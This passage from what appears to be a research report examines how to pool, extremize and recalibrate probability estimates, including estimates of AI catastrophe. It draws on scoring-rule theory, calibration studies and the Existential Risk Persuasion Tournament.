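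The weights may need to change after the update, because the evidence also bears on whom to believe. If the evidence had a 50% chance of appearing given a coming catastrophe and a 5% chance otherwise, the person at 10% gave it a 9.5% chance of appearing and the person at 0.01% gave it a 5.0% chance. Bayes' rule then raises the first person's weight from 50% to 65%. With the new weights, linear pooling after the update also gives 34.5%, so the inconsistency disappears. Linear pooling is therefore consistent for someone who thinks that one of the two people is right and is learning which.

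Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of using the evidence well. They recommend geometric pooling when everyone's opinion is based on the same information. When people have private information, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them. Elkin and Pettigrew find that no single method works for every purpose.

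### How a scoring rule selects an average

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) connects each average to a way of scoring forecasts. In the paper's example, a client pays a consultant according to the score of one forecast. The consultant knows nothing about the subject, and hires two experts, paying each half of what their own forecast would have earned. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that exactly one forecast gives the consultant the largest guaranteed profit, which is the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities if the client uses the Brier score and the geometric mean of their odds if the client uses the logarithmic score.

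Suppose the experts say 99% and 0.01%. Under the logarithmic score, a consultant who reports 9.0% beats the experts' average score by 3.2 bits whether or not the event happens, while reporting 49.5% guarantees a margin of only 2.3 bits. Under the Brier score, reporting 49.5% beats the experts' average by 0.245 in either case, while reporting 9.0% would do 0.33 worse than their average if the event happened.

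Neyman and Roughgarden describe the choice of score as a value judgment. Someone who picks the logarithmic score treats 1% and 0.1% as quite different, while someone who picks the Brier score treats them as very similar. Their result makes it consistent to average on the scale where one wants precision. But it guarantees only that the average will outscore an expert chosen at random, so if both experts' probabilities are far too high, the average will be far too high on either scale.

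### A test on 176 questions

Researchers compared the scales directly using forecasts that 1,401 volunteers made through the website of the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System, a research project. They took 176 questions with known answers, all asking whether some event would happen by a certain date, such as a Greek default in July 2011. To correct the forecasts, they fitted a slope and a shift in log-odds on nine tenths of the questions, then scored the corrected forecasts on the remaining tenth. They repeated this ten times so that each question was tested once.

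| Method | Brier score | Improvement on the simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of probabilities | 0.153 | |
| Average the probabilities, then recalibrate | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the log-odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| The same, with a separate correction for each person | 0.110 | 28.2% |

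Averaging recalibrated forecasts as log-odds beat averaging them as probabilities, and beat the simple average on 86% of the questions. Fitting a separate correction for each person gave a slightly better mean score than fitting one correction for everyone, but the single correction did better on 131 of the 176 questions.

The test supports using log-odds to combine ordinary forecasts, but it leaves some doubt about why they did better. The researchers did not try averaging the log-odds without a correction, so these scores don't show how the two plain averages compare. The fitted correction in the log-odds version had a slope of 1.16 and a shift that halved the odds. It turned 10% into 3.8%, 50% into 33% and 90% into 86%. The volunteers' main error was therefore overestimating the chance that something would happen, and most of the events did not happen. A correction toward 50% would have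 made their low forecasts worse.

The test also provides little information about extreme estimates. The researchers changed every forecast of 0% to 0.1% and every forecast of 100% to 99.9%. Even without that change, the Brier score would barely distinguish between estimates below 1%.

### Why forecasters make averages more extreme

People who combine forecasts often "extremize" the average, pushing it toward 0% or 100% instead of moderating it. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) explains why this helps.

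Random errors pull an average of probabilities toward 50%, just as one person's uncertainty about the right log-odds pulls their probability toward 50%. Suppose the right answer is 99% and two people miss it by a factor of ten in the odds, in opposite directions. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 95.4%, but averaging their log-odds gives 99%. Baron and colleagues say that averaging log-odds arguably avoids the problem altogether.

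The other explanation applies to both averages. Each person allows for their own ignorance, but the group knows more than any of its members. Suppose the chance of rain starts at 50%, and two forecasters have independent evidence that each favors rain by 4 to 1. Each says 80%, so any average of the two is also 80%. Their combined evidence favors rain by 16 to 1, so the right answer is 94%. If their evidence came from the same satellite picture, 80% would be correct. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* presents a model that gives the best amount of extremizing as a function of how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

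The formula for dependent sources in the discussion of overcounted evidence also gives the size of this correction. If k forecasters started from the same prior and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average distance from the prior in log-odds should be multiplied by k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. For ten forecasters, the factor is 10 if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.8 if the correlation is 0.5, and 1.1 if it is 0.9.

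Analysts fit the extremizing factor to past questions. Satopää (2014) describes one such method, which averages the forecasters' log-odds and then extremizes the result. According to the blog post *Aggregating forecasts*, the factor that gave the best Brier score lay between 1.161 and 3.921. That range is too wide to use on extreme estimates. Averaging 10% and 0.01% in log-odds gives 0.33%, which the lower factor reduces to 0.13% and the higher one to about one in five billion.

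Extremizing away from 50% can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose two people start from a 1% risk of catastrophe and each finds independent evidence that favors it 10 to 1. Each arrives at 9.2%, and their combined evidence supports 50%. Doubling the log-odds of 9.2% gives 1.0%, but doubling its distance from the prior in log-odds gives the correct 50%. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends measuring from the base rate for this reason. On several public data sets, its method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases. This adjustment was needed more often when the forecasts lay on both sides of the base rate, as 10% and 0.01% do if the base rate for catastrophe is 1%.

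*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also warns that an extra adjustable factor gives analysts another chance to make a mistake. Results from AI forecasters are also mixed. The developers of AIA Forecaster extremize, but extremizing made GPT-5.1's forecasts less accurate in the 2026 test by Yuan and colleagues. The case for extremizing p(doom) is weak because people publish their figures and read the same arguments, so their information overlaps heavily. Still, the research shows that an individual can be overconfident while the average of a group is underconfident, so someone who has already averaged their estimate with other people's should not automatically moderate the result again.

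### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

The choice of average decided the headline figure in Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a prize contest on AI risk. Bates argued for a 1.6% chance of an AI catastrophe, given that someone invents human-level AI. The Future Fund, the grant-maker that held the contest, had put that chance at 15%.

Bates used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, such as "aligned AI is harder to build than misaligned AI" and "the AI gains enough power to disempower humanity". Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, given the earlier ones. The average answers for each step ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying the six averages gives a risk of 18.7%.

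Bates then borrowed a technique that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to study why humans see no alien civilizations. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. A single low answer makes the product low, and the other answers can't raise it because no probability can exceed 100%. More than half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The geometric mean of their odds gave the 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the risks was 9.65%, which would hardly have challenged the fund's view.

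Critics objected that someone who is unsure which of several probabilities is correct should bet according to their arithmetic mean. One critic, who worked for the foundation behind the contest, imagined a bet that pays $80 if an event happens and costs $20 if it does not. The chance of the event is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives 9.0%, which would imply an average loss of $11. The same reasoning applies when one person is uncertain about the log-odds.

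Another critic found a contradiction in the results. The simulations gave a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability of catastrophe, and 2.7% is already more than 1.6%.

A separate objection was to shuffling answers between people. Suppose Aida gives every step 10% and Bjorn gives every step 99%. Aida's overall risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the arithmetic mean is 47%. If a computer instead picks one of their two answers at random for each step, the arithmetic mean falls to 2.6%. Shuffling assumes that someone who is optimistic about one step is no more likely to be optimistic about the next. Bates called this the strongest argument against the method and calculated what happens without shuffling.

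| Order of calculation | Arithmetic mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | about 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Shuffle the answers, multiply, then average | 9.6% | 1.6% |

The arithmetic results differ by a factor of less than two, and the geometric results by a factor of almost twelve. Most answers for single steps are above 50%, where the geometric mean tends to be higher than the arithmetic mean, but most of the products are far below 50%, where it tends to be lower. Anyone who prefers the geometric mean therefore has to explain why they apply it to the final risk and not to the steps.

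Bates replied that neither average was clearly right and that the preference for the geometric mean was weak. The essay's main point was the spread of the results, because the best policy may differ between a low-risk world and a high-risk one. Bates compared this to buying a house in an area where the average risk of fire is 10% a year, but the houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% risk and the rest have 1%. The buyer should find out who did the wiring before paying for insurance or selling.

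This is a good argument for more research, but it does not justify the 1.6% figure. An average of 10% means that about 184 of every 1,000 houses have the bad wiring, and an insurer should expect 100 fires a year. An insurer who set premiums by the geometric mean of odds, 2.3%, would expect only 23.

Some participants defended the geometric mean because Bates had surveyed a group, and that method has a good record for combining forecasts. One rule of thumb from the debate is to use the geometric mean for people's all-things-considered forecasts and the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. For the people at 10% and 0.01%, the choice therefore depends on why they disagree. If both are interpreting the same evidence with some random error, the geometric mean of 0.33% is a reasonable compromise. If one of them understands AI correctly and the other does not, and nobody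 can tell which, the answer is the arithmetic mean of 5%.

Bates's survey gives some support to the second reading. Keeping each person's answers together raised the arithmetic mean from 9.6% to 17.3%, as one would expect if people who worry about one step also worry about the others. This fits a disagreement between whole views of AI better than it fits independent errors, although the sample was only 42 volunteers. The survey doesn't show how much weight each view deserves, and on the probability scale a small estimate depends heavily on that weight. An optimist at 0.01% who gives the 10% view a one in ten chance of being right should say 1.0%, and one who gives it a one in a hundred chance should say 0.11%.

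## Which scale fits the record of human miscalibration

Records of past judgments can help in choosing between the two rules, because the rules imply different accuracy for very confident people. If the linear rule is right, accuracy levels off, and someone who gives odds of a million to one is right hardly more often than someone who gives odds of 100 to one. Accuracy keeps rising with the stated odds if the log-odds rule is right, but more slowly than those odds imply. To test which rule fits, researchers need questions with known answers and people who distinguish between degrees of near-certainty.

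### Students who were a million to one sure

*Knowing with Certainty* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1977) meets both conditions. In its second experiment, students saw pairs of causes of death, chose the one they thought was more common in the United States, and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100:1, they were right 73% of the time, rather than the 99% those odds imply. At 1,000:1 they were right 81% of the time, and at a million to one, 90%.

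The table compares these results with both rules. The anchor is 50% because a guess between two answers is right half the time. A weight of 53% makes the linear rule match the result at 100:1 exactly.

| Stated odds | Students were right | Linear rule, w = 53% | Log-odds rule, g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 64% | 57.8% | 53.5% |
| 100:1 | 73% | 73.0% | 71.5% |
| 1,000:1 | 81% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
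| 10,000:1 | 87% | 73.5% | 86.3% |
| 1,000,000:1 | 90% | 73.5% | 94.1% |

The linear rule's prediction is 17 percentage points too low at a million to one. A weight of about a third would spread the errors more evenly, but the rule would then predict about 83% at both 100:1 and a million to one, while the students' accuracy rose from 73% to 90%. On the log-odds scale, a slope of 0.2 comes within about 4 points of every result from 100:1 upward. It fails at 2:1, where the students were almost as accurate as they thought and a slope of 0.83 fits.

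Neither rule reproduces the whole curve. The students were fairly well calibrated up to about 3:1. Their accuracy then hardly rose until 100:1, after which it climbed again. A log-odds rule with a slope of 0.12 and a shift comes within 4 points of all five results in the table, but it implies that answers given even odds are right 62% of the time, whereas the students got about half of those right.

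Some of the students may not have understood odds. Fischhoff and colleagues therefore explained probability and odds more carefully to later groups, and also tried general-knowledge questions. These groups were less overconfident, but they were still wrong on about one in twenty of the answers to which they gave odds of a million to one, which again gives a slope of about 0.2. Participants also trusted their odds enough to stake money on them.

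Corrections this large would drastically change extreme estimates of catastrophe. Yampolskiy's 99.99% would fall to 86% under the log-odds rule and 73% under the linear rule, and an estimate of 0.01% would rise to 14% and 27%, respectively. But the 50% anchor came from the experiment's design, in which every question had two answers and one was correct. Questions about catastrophe have no such built-in anchor. With an anchor of 1% and the same slope and weight, 0.01% would become 0.40% under the log-odds rule and 0.54% under the linear rule, so the anchor would matter far more than the scale.

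Pooling the answers of many students also makes the curve hard to interpret. If four fifths of the answers at a million to one came from students who knew and one fifth from students who were guessing, 90% of the answers would be correct. That is a linear rule with a weight of 20%. By the same calculation, the share of guesses would be 53% at 100:1, 38% at 1,000:1 and 26% at 10,000:1. The table therefore rules out a linear rule with one fixed weight, but arguments could still fail completely, as long as they fail less often when people are more confident.

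### Rare things seem more common than they are

A different body of research also favors log-odds, but it points in the opposite direction. Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, collected studies in which people judged frequencies by eye or from memory, detected signals, or chose between gambles. In all of them, a straight line in log-odds described the distortion well:

L(judged p) = γ × L(true p) + a constant.

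One of their data sets came from the psychologist Fred Attneave, who asked people how often each letter appears in English text. Letters are a useful test of how people estimate small proportions, because even the most common letter, e, makes up only about an eighth of ordinary text.

When γ is below 1, people overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones. If γ is 1/2 and people judge 50% correctly, something that happens 0.01% of the time seems to happen 1% of the time. Doubling the log-odds undoes the distortion, moving the judgment from 1% back to 0.01%. This correction is the reverse of the optimist's concession at the start of the report.

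The students who gave odds of 100:1 made the opposite error, putting the chance of a wrong answer at 1% when it was 27%. Both findings can be true because the students were judging how far to trust their own answers, while the people in Attneave's study were judging how common something was.

An estimate of 0.01% for an AI catastrophe could be either kind of judgment. Someone who has an argument that AI is safe and is 99.99% sure of it resembles the students, and should probably raise the estimate. Someone who based the estimate on how common other rare disasters are may already have overestimated the risk, in which case moving toward 50% would make the error worse. Similarly, a pessimist who says 99% may be too sure of an argument or underestimating how often something very common happens.

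The average distortion also does not apply to everyone. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people watched a series of displays and reported the relative frequency in the last one. Most of them overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the reverse.

The slope from a study of gambles can't be used directly to correct a belief, because such a study measures how much a probability influences a decision. A person who pays for a 1% chance of a prize as if it were a 5% chance may believe that the chance is 1% and enjoy the hope of winning.

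### How random error imitates overconfidence

*Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) explains how the two patterns can occur in the same set of judgments without any consistent bias. If people's estimates contain random errors, which pattern a researcher finds depends on whether they group the estimates by the probabilities people gave or by the correct ones.

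For example, a forecaster might face many events, with correct probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70% in equal numbers. The forecaster states the correct figure, a figure 20 percentage points too low, and a figure 20 percentage points too high, each a third of the time.

| Stated probability | Right probabilities behind it | How often the events happen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 30% and 50% | 40% |
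| 50% | 30%, 50% and 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 50% and 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% |

When forecasts are grouped by stated probability, the forecaster looks badly overconfident, since events given a 90% probability happen only 70% of the time. When they are grouped by the right probability, there is no bias. If the right figure is 70%, the forecaster says 50%, 70% or 90% equally often, which averages to 70%. The extreme forecasts are wrong because of these errors rather than a general tendency to exaggerate.

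Near the ends of the scale, errors have more room on one side than on the other. If the right figure is 95% and the forecaster can be 20 points off in either direction, the statements are 75%, 95% and 100%, because the scale stops at 100%. They average 90%, so the forecaster looks too cautious. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, repeat this explanation for why people overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones.

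The forecaster in the table should still moderate. Anyone who hears "90%" from this person should believe 70%, whether the cause is bias or noise. A linear rule with a weight of 1/2 and an anchor of 50% fits exactly, because the errors are the same size in percentage points everywhere. If they were the same size in log-odds, the log-odds rule would fit instead. The anchor is 50% only because the right answers average 50%.

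A forecaster can also cancel much of the random error in an estimate by making it several times, each time from a fresh start, and averaging the results. Averaging does not reduce bias, such as consistent exaggeration.

### Whether the mind measures in percentage points or log-odds

If the size of the errors decides which rule fits, it matters whether people are equally precise everywhere on the scale. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares models of how the brain represents a probability. In each model, the brain converts the probability p into an internal signal F(p) with random noise added, then makes the best estimate it can from that noisy signal and its experience of which values are common. If F is a straight line, a step from 1% to 2% is as hard to notice as a step from 50% to 51%. If F is the log-odds, people are much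 more precise near 0% and 100% than near 50%.

A model that is linear on the probability scale predicts that bias is largest at 0 and 1, because errors there can only go inward. If the model is linear in log-odds instead, the bias shrinks to zero at both ends and peaks somewhere between each end and the middle, which is the pattern psychologists usually observe.

Tong and colleagues tested the models on three sets of data. In the first, 86 people judged what share of the dots in a picture had a certain color, and only the models with finer steps near 0% and 100% reproduced the bias. In the second, 153 people made 187,150 choices between gambles, and the models with finer steps near the ends also fitted clearly better than those with even steps. In the third, 75 people priced lotteries, and the difference was marginal.

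These results favor log-odds over percentage points, but with limits that matter for extreme estimates. Tong and colleagues argue that the brain can't be infinitely precise, so the log-odds scale in their model has ends:

F(p) = log[(p + β) / (1 − p + β)],

where β is a small positive number. For probabilities well above β, this is nearly the ordinary log-odds. For probabilities well below it, the scale becomes almost a straight line again. If β were 1%, for example, the step from 1% to 10% would be about 21 times as large as the step from 0.01% to 0.1%, although the two are nearly equal in true log-odds. A person like this could tell 1% from 10% easily and would have almost no feeling for the difference between 0.01% and 0.1%.

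Even a mind that worked perfectly in log-odds would not need to distort probabilities by a constant slope. When the noise is small and no value is more common than another, the average bias in the model is

2σ²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in natural log-odds. For small p this is about 2σ²p, a fixed percentage of p. With a σ of 0.3, people would overestimate 1% by about 18%, and one in a million by about 18% too. Halving the log-odds multiplies those two numbers by about 9 and 1,000. A fixed percentage is a shift in log-odds, like the one that comes from averaging over uncertain log-odds.

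Judgments are also pulled toward values a person has often seen. Tong and colleagues showed 26 people pictures in which the share of dots clustered around two values, equally far above and below 50%. Their judgments moved toward those two values, and a model with a single fixed anchor could not reproduce this. The natural anchor for a judgment is therefore whatever value has been common before. Human extinction has never happened, so experience provides no such anchor for its probability.

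### Practised forecasters

The Good Judgment Project, a research group that included Tetlock, recruited 2,860 people to forecast world politics in a competition run by an American intelligence research agency. Over three years they made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as who would win an election in Taiwan. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, took the outcome that each forecaster thought most likely and compared its stated probability with the result. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure and were right 63.3% of the time.

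This is much better than the students did, and better than the 9 percentage points of overconfidence in an earlier literature review that Moore and colleagues cite. The participants had advantages that most people who state a p(doom) lack. They spent hours each week on research, received a score for every forecast, and could revise their numbers daily as news arrived.

Forecasters were still overconfident at the high end. Forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time, and forecasts of 100% came true only 84% of the time. With an anchor of 50%, either a linear rule with a weight of 11% or a log-odds rule with a slope of 0.75 fits the result at 95%. With those settings, the linear rule lowers forecasts of 100% to 94%, and the log-odds rule leaves them at 100%. Both are too high. No version of either rule can fit both results, because forecasts of 100% came true less often than forecasts of 95%.

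Forecasts made with complete certainty made up 7.8% of the total. If each forecast counts equally, their 16-point error accounts for about 1.2 of the 2.1 points of overall overconfidence. The error was largest when people made extreme forecasts soon after a question opened. Moore and colleagues compare these forecasters to baseball players who swing for a home run and risk striking out. Because the contest had a public ranking, some may have overstated their confidence to win, so part of the error may not reflect their real beliefs.

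An hour of online training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, from 4.3 points to 2.0, and reduced it from 2.8 points to 0.7 among teams. The training taught forecasters to check how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions, including their own from different occasions, and to watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution. Forecasters in their third year were about as well calibrated as those in their first, and those who called themselves experts did no better than the rest.

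Applying the students' correction to these forecasters would make their forecasts much less accurate. A slope of 0.2 turns 95% into 64%, when the right figure was 90%. Someone with a good record on hard questions therefore has a reason to moderate far less than the average student, at least within the range the record covers. That range is limited here because the agency avoided questions about events it thought had a chance below 10% or above 90%.

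Looking only at the favored outcome can also hide a bias. A forecaster whose odds for change are always twice the correct odds will say 30% when the right figure is 17.6%, and 70% when it is 53.8%. In both cases the forecaster gives the favored outcome a 70% probability, but it comes true 82.4% of the time in the first case and 53.8% in the second. If the cases are equally common, the average is 68.1%, so the forecaster looks almost perfectly calibrated at 70%.

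This worry is realistic because the volunteers in the test on 176 questions had this bias. Correcting it would reduce a small estimated probability of catastrophe, while shrinking that probability toward 50% would increase it.

### Slopes fitted to economists' forecasts

Han and Budescu used a European Central Bank survey that asks professional economists about inflation, growth and unemployment. The economists divide 100% among ranges, such as inflation between 2.0% and 2.4%. Han and Budescu adjusted each distribution in log-odds, with equal shares for all ranges as the anchor, and calculated which slope would have given the best score.

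The median slope was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for growth and 0.73 for unemployment. A typical forecast therefore needed little change for inflation or growth, and moderate shrinking for unemployment. But individual slopes ranged from almost 0 to well above 10. In early 2001, one economist spread the forecast for that year's inflation over four ranges and put only 30% on the correct one. A slope of 0.62 would have improved the score. Another put 70% on the correct range, and the best slope, 3.91, raised that to 99%.

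These slopes show that two experts forecasting the same number in the same quarter can need opposite corrections. But Han and Budescu calculated them in hindsight, one forecast at a time, so they don't show that anybody could have known in advance which economist to moderate. For inflation and growth, the average slope tended to rise with longer forecast horizons, because a minority of cautious long-range forecasts needed to become much more extreme. The median slope stayed below 1 in most groups.

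The next table applies the slopes from these records to the two estimates that run through the report, using an anchor of 50%.

| Record | Slope | 99% becomes | 0.01% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, odds of 100:1 and above | 0.2 | 71.5% | 13.7% |
| Economists, unemployment | 0.73 | 96.7% | 0.12% |
| Geopolitical forecasters, at 95% confidence | 0.75 | 96.9% | 0.10% |
| Economists, inflation | 0.91 | 98.5% | 0.02% |
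| Economists, growth | 1.05 | 99.2% | 0.006% |

Turning 99% into 90% requires a slope of 0.48, which lies between the students' slope and all the others. The optimist's result depends even more on the choice of record, since the highest value in the last column is about 2,000 times the lowest. All of the figures in that column, except perhaps the students', also come from extrapolating a slope far beyond the forecasts used to estimate it.

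### AI forecasters

AI systems offer a cleaner test of the two scales because they can answer thousands of questions and researchers can ask them the same question repeatedly. The evidence so far does not show a stable slope. Yuan and colleagues found that both shrinking and stretching the log-odds of GPT-5.1's forecasts made them less accurate, while shrinking the probabilities linearly helped slightly.

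Yuan and colleagues also tried two other linear rules. One gave each question its own weight, moving a forecast further when the model's repeated answers to that question disagreed more, and improved the Brier score by 1.6%. The other lowered every forecast by the same proportion, which is a linear rule with an anchor of 0%, and improved the score by 1.2%. They concluded that the form of the shrinkage made no meaningful difference to performance.

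Averaging ten separate forecasts of the same question improved the score by 6.6%, several times as much as any of the shrinkage rules did. One would expect this if much of the error was random. A person with an extreme estimate could copy the method by working through the question again some weeks later, without looking at the old number, and averaging the old and new estimates. GPT-5.1 was also told to give a well-calibrated forecast and that the scoring would penalize overconfidence, which may have reduced the need for moderation.

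### Low probabilities for AI progress that happened

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament deals more directly with catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022, asking 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions. The institute published the first accuracy results in September 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

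According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems achieved, and how two of the earlier rules would have changed the superforecasters' figures.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Superforecasters, log-odds, g = 0.5, anchor 50% | Superforecasters, linear, w = 10%, anchor 10% |
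|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 24.3% | 9.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% | 21.8% | 7.5% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% | 33.4% | 19.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 23.2% | 9.8% |

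Halving the log-odds would have brought the superforecasters close to the experts on average. The linear rule would have changed almost nothing, because its anchor is 10% and the superforecasters' average was already about 10%. A linear rule with a weight of 18.4% and an anchor of 50% would have raised their average to 17%. Much of the difference between the rules therefore again comes from the anchor.

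These four questions are a poor basis for a general rule because the outcome was "yes" every time. Any correction that raises the probabilities improves the score on such a list, and the best correction would be to say 100%. Judging whether the superforecasters' low numbers were too low in general requires counting the unlikely events that did not happen as well. The institute reports that there were many of these, which is partly why a simple method that predicted no change beat the individual forecasters.

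Raising a forecast from 2.3% to 13.3% improves its Brier score by 0.203 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.017 if it does not. The change improves the average score only if such events happen more than 7.8% of the time (the midpoint of the two forecasts), and one gold medal isn't enough to show that they do.

A single mistaken belief, that AI would improve slowly, explains the four results much better than four independent surprises would. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. Someone who expected slow progress would have been wrong on every question that depended on it, however carefully they worked out each answer. The error therefore resembles a flawed theory more than a habit of choosing numbers too close to zero.

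On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. A general rule to expect more change than seems likely would have improved the AI forecasts but made these worse.

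Underestimating AI progress does not by itself mean underestimating AI risk. Faster progress leaves less time to solve safety problems, but a person can expect capable AI soon and still think it will be safe. The institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk by 2100. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate overall. The results so far give no reason to use either the more worried or the less worried participants as the anchor for everyone else.

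More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a probability of 1%, and the experts gave it 9%.

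## Measuring and checking estimates below 1%

For probabilities below 1%, the wording of a question can change people's answers more than any correction for overconfidence would. The best figures on this come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

### The tournament's estimates

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants first gave forecasts in private, then argued about them online in teams, with cash prizes for the explanations their teammates found most useful. The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, and the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

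These experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, and 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Whether the discussion brought the groups closer depends on the scale. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, gave each group's median probability of extinction caused by AI. The AI experts went from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but by less than a fifth in log-odds, from 3.7 bits to 3.0. Karger said that anyone who cares only about ratios would see little convergence. Both groups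 moved away from 50%, so the superforecasters made no concession to the experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

### Asking the same people twice

The institute put the same questions to 912 college graduates recruited online. Their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then surveyed the same sample again, this time showing people about ten events with known probabilities and asking them to fill in the X in a "1 in X" chance of extinction. The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

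| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Public, in percent | Public, as "1 in X" with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The new form lowered the median probability of extinction from any cause by 5 percentage points, or by a factor of 750,000. On the log-odds scale, the drop was 19.6 bits, which is how far evidence of about 790,000 to 1 against extinction should move an estimate.

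The second form changed both the format and the examples, so the survey cannot show how much each contributed. The format might matter because people see percentages and odds in different settings. One commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that percentages usually describe events like elections, with chances between 5% and 95%, while "one in a million" suggests lotteries. A person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely could answer 1% on one form and one in a million on the other.

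Research on how people read risks also gives a reason to expect lower answers in the second format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that a 5% chance of death generally seems less risky than a 1 in 20 chance. Someone who has a fixed level of worry in mind might therefore write a larger number when answering in percent. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people who were asked how many slopes or days out of 100 would have an avalanche gave lower answers in some cases than people who were asked for a percentage. However, that study's response slider accepted only whole numbers, so it could not have detected differences below 1%.

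The examples probably had a large influence on people's answers. Karger's team later repeated the survey without the lowest-probability examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction by AI was as unlikely as anything they had been shown. Percentages can be just as vague. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

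A commenter proposed an experiment to separate the two explanations. One group would see the rare events in percent, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would see only fairly common events as "1 in X", such as a die landing on five. If the examples cause the tiny estimates, the first group should be the one to give them.

### Whether experts are affected too

A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, thought the form had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The first commenter agreed but said a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the form lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of a thousand instead of a million, their 0.38% for AI would become about 1 in 260,000.

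As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second form on either group. The tournament had also given participants examples in its background reading, which included earlier published estimates of AI risk in percent.

Showing people comparison risks can also improve their estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely a person in the United States was to die from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, an increase of at least fourteenfold. Karger said the answer was around 1 in 50,000.

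Psychologists call an ordered list of such examples a risk ladder. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* notes that earlier researchers had systematically studied ladders only for explaining risks to people, not for asking them for estimates. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was running a large experiment on ways of asking about low probabilities. The first few hundred responses favored some methods over others, but Karger did not yet know whether those differences would persist.

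### Moderating an answer that the format has already moved

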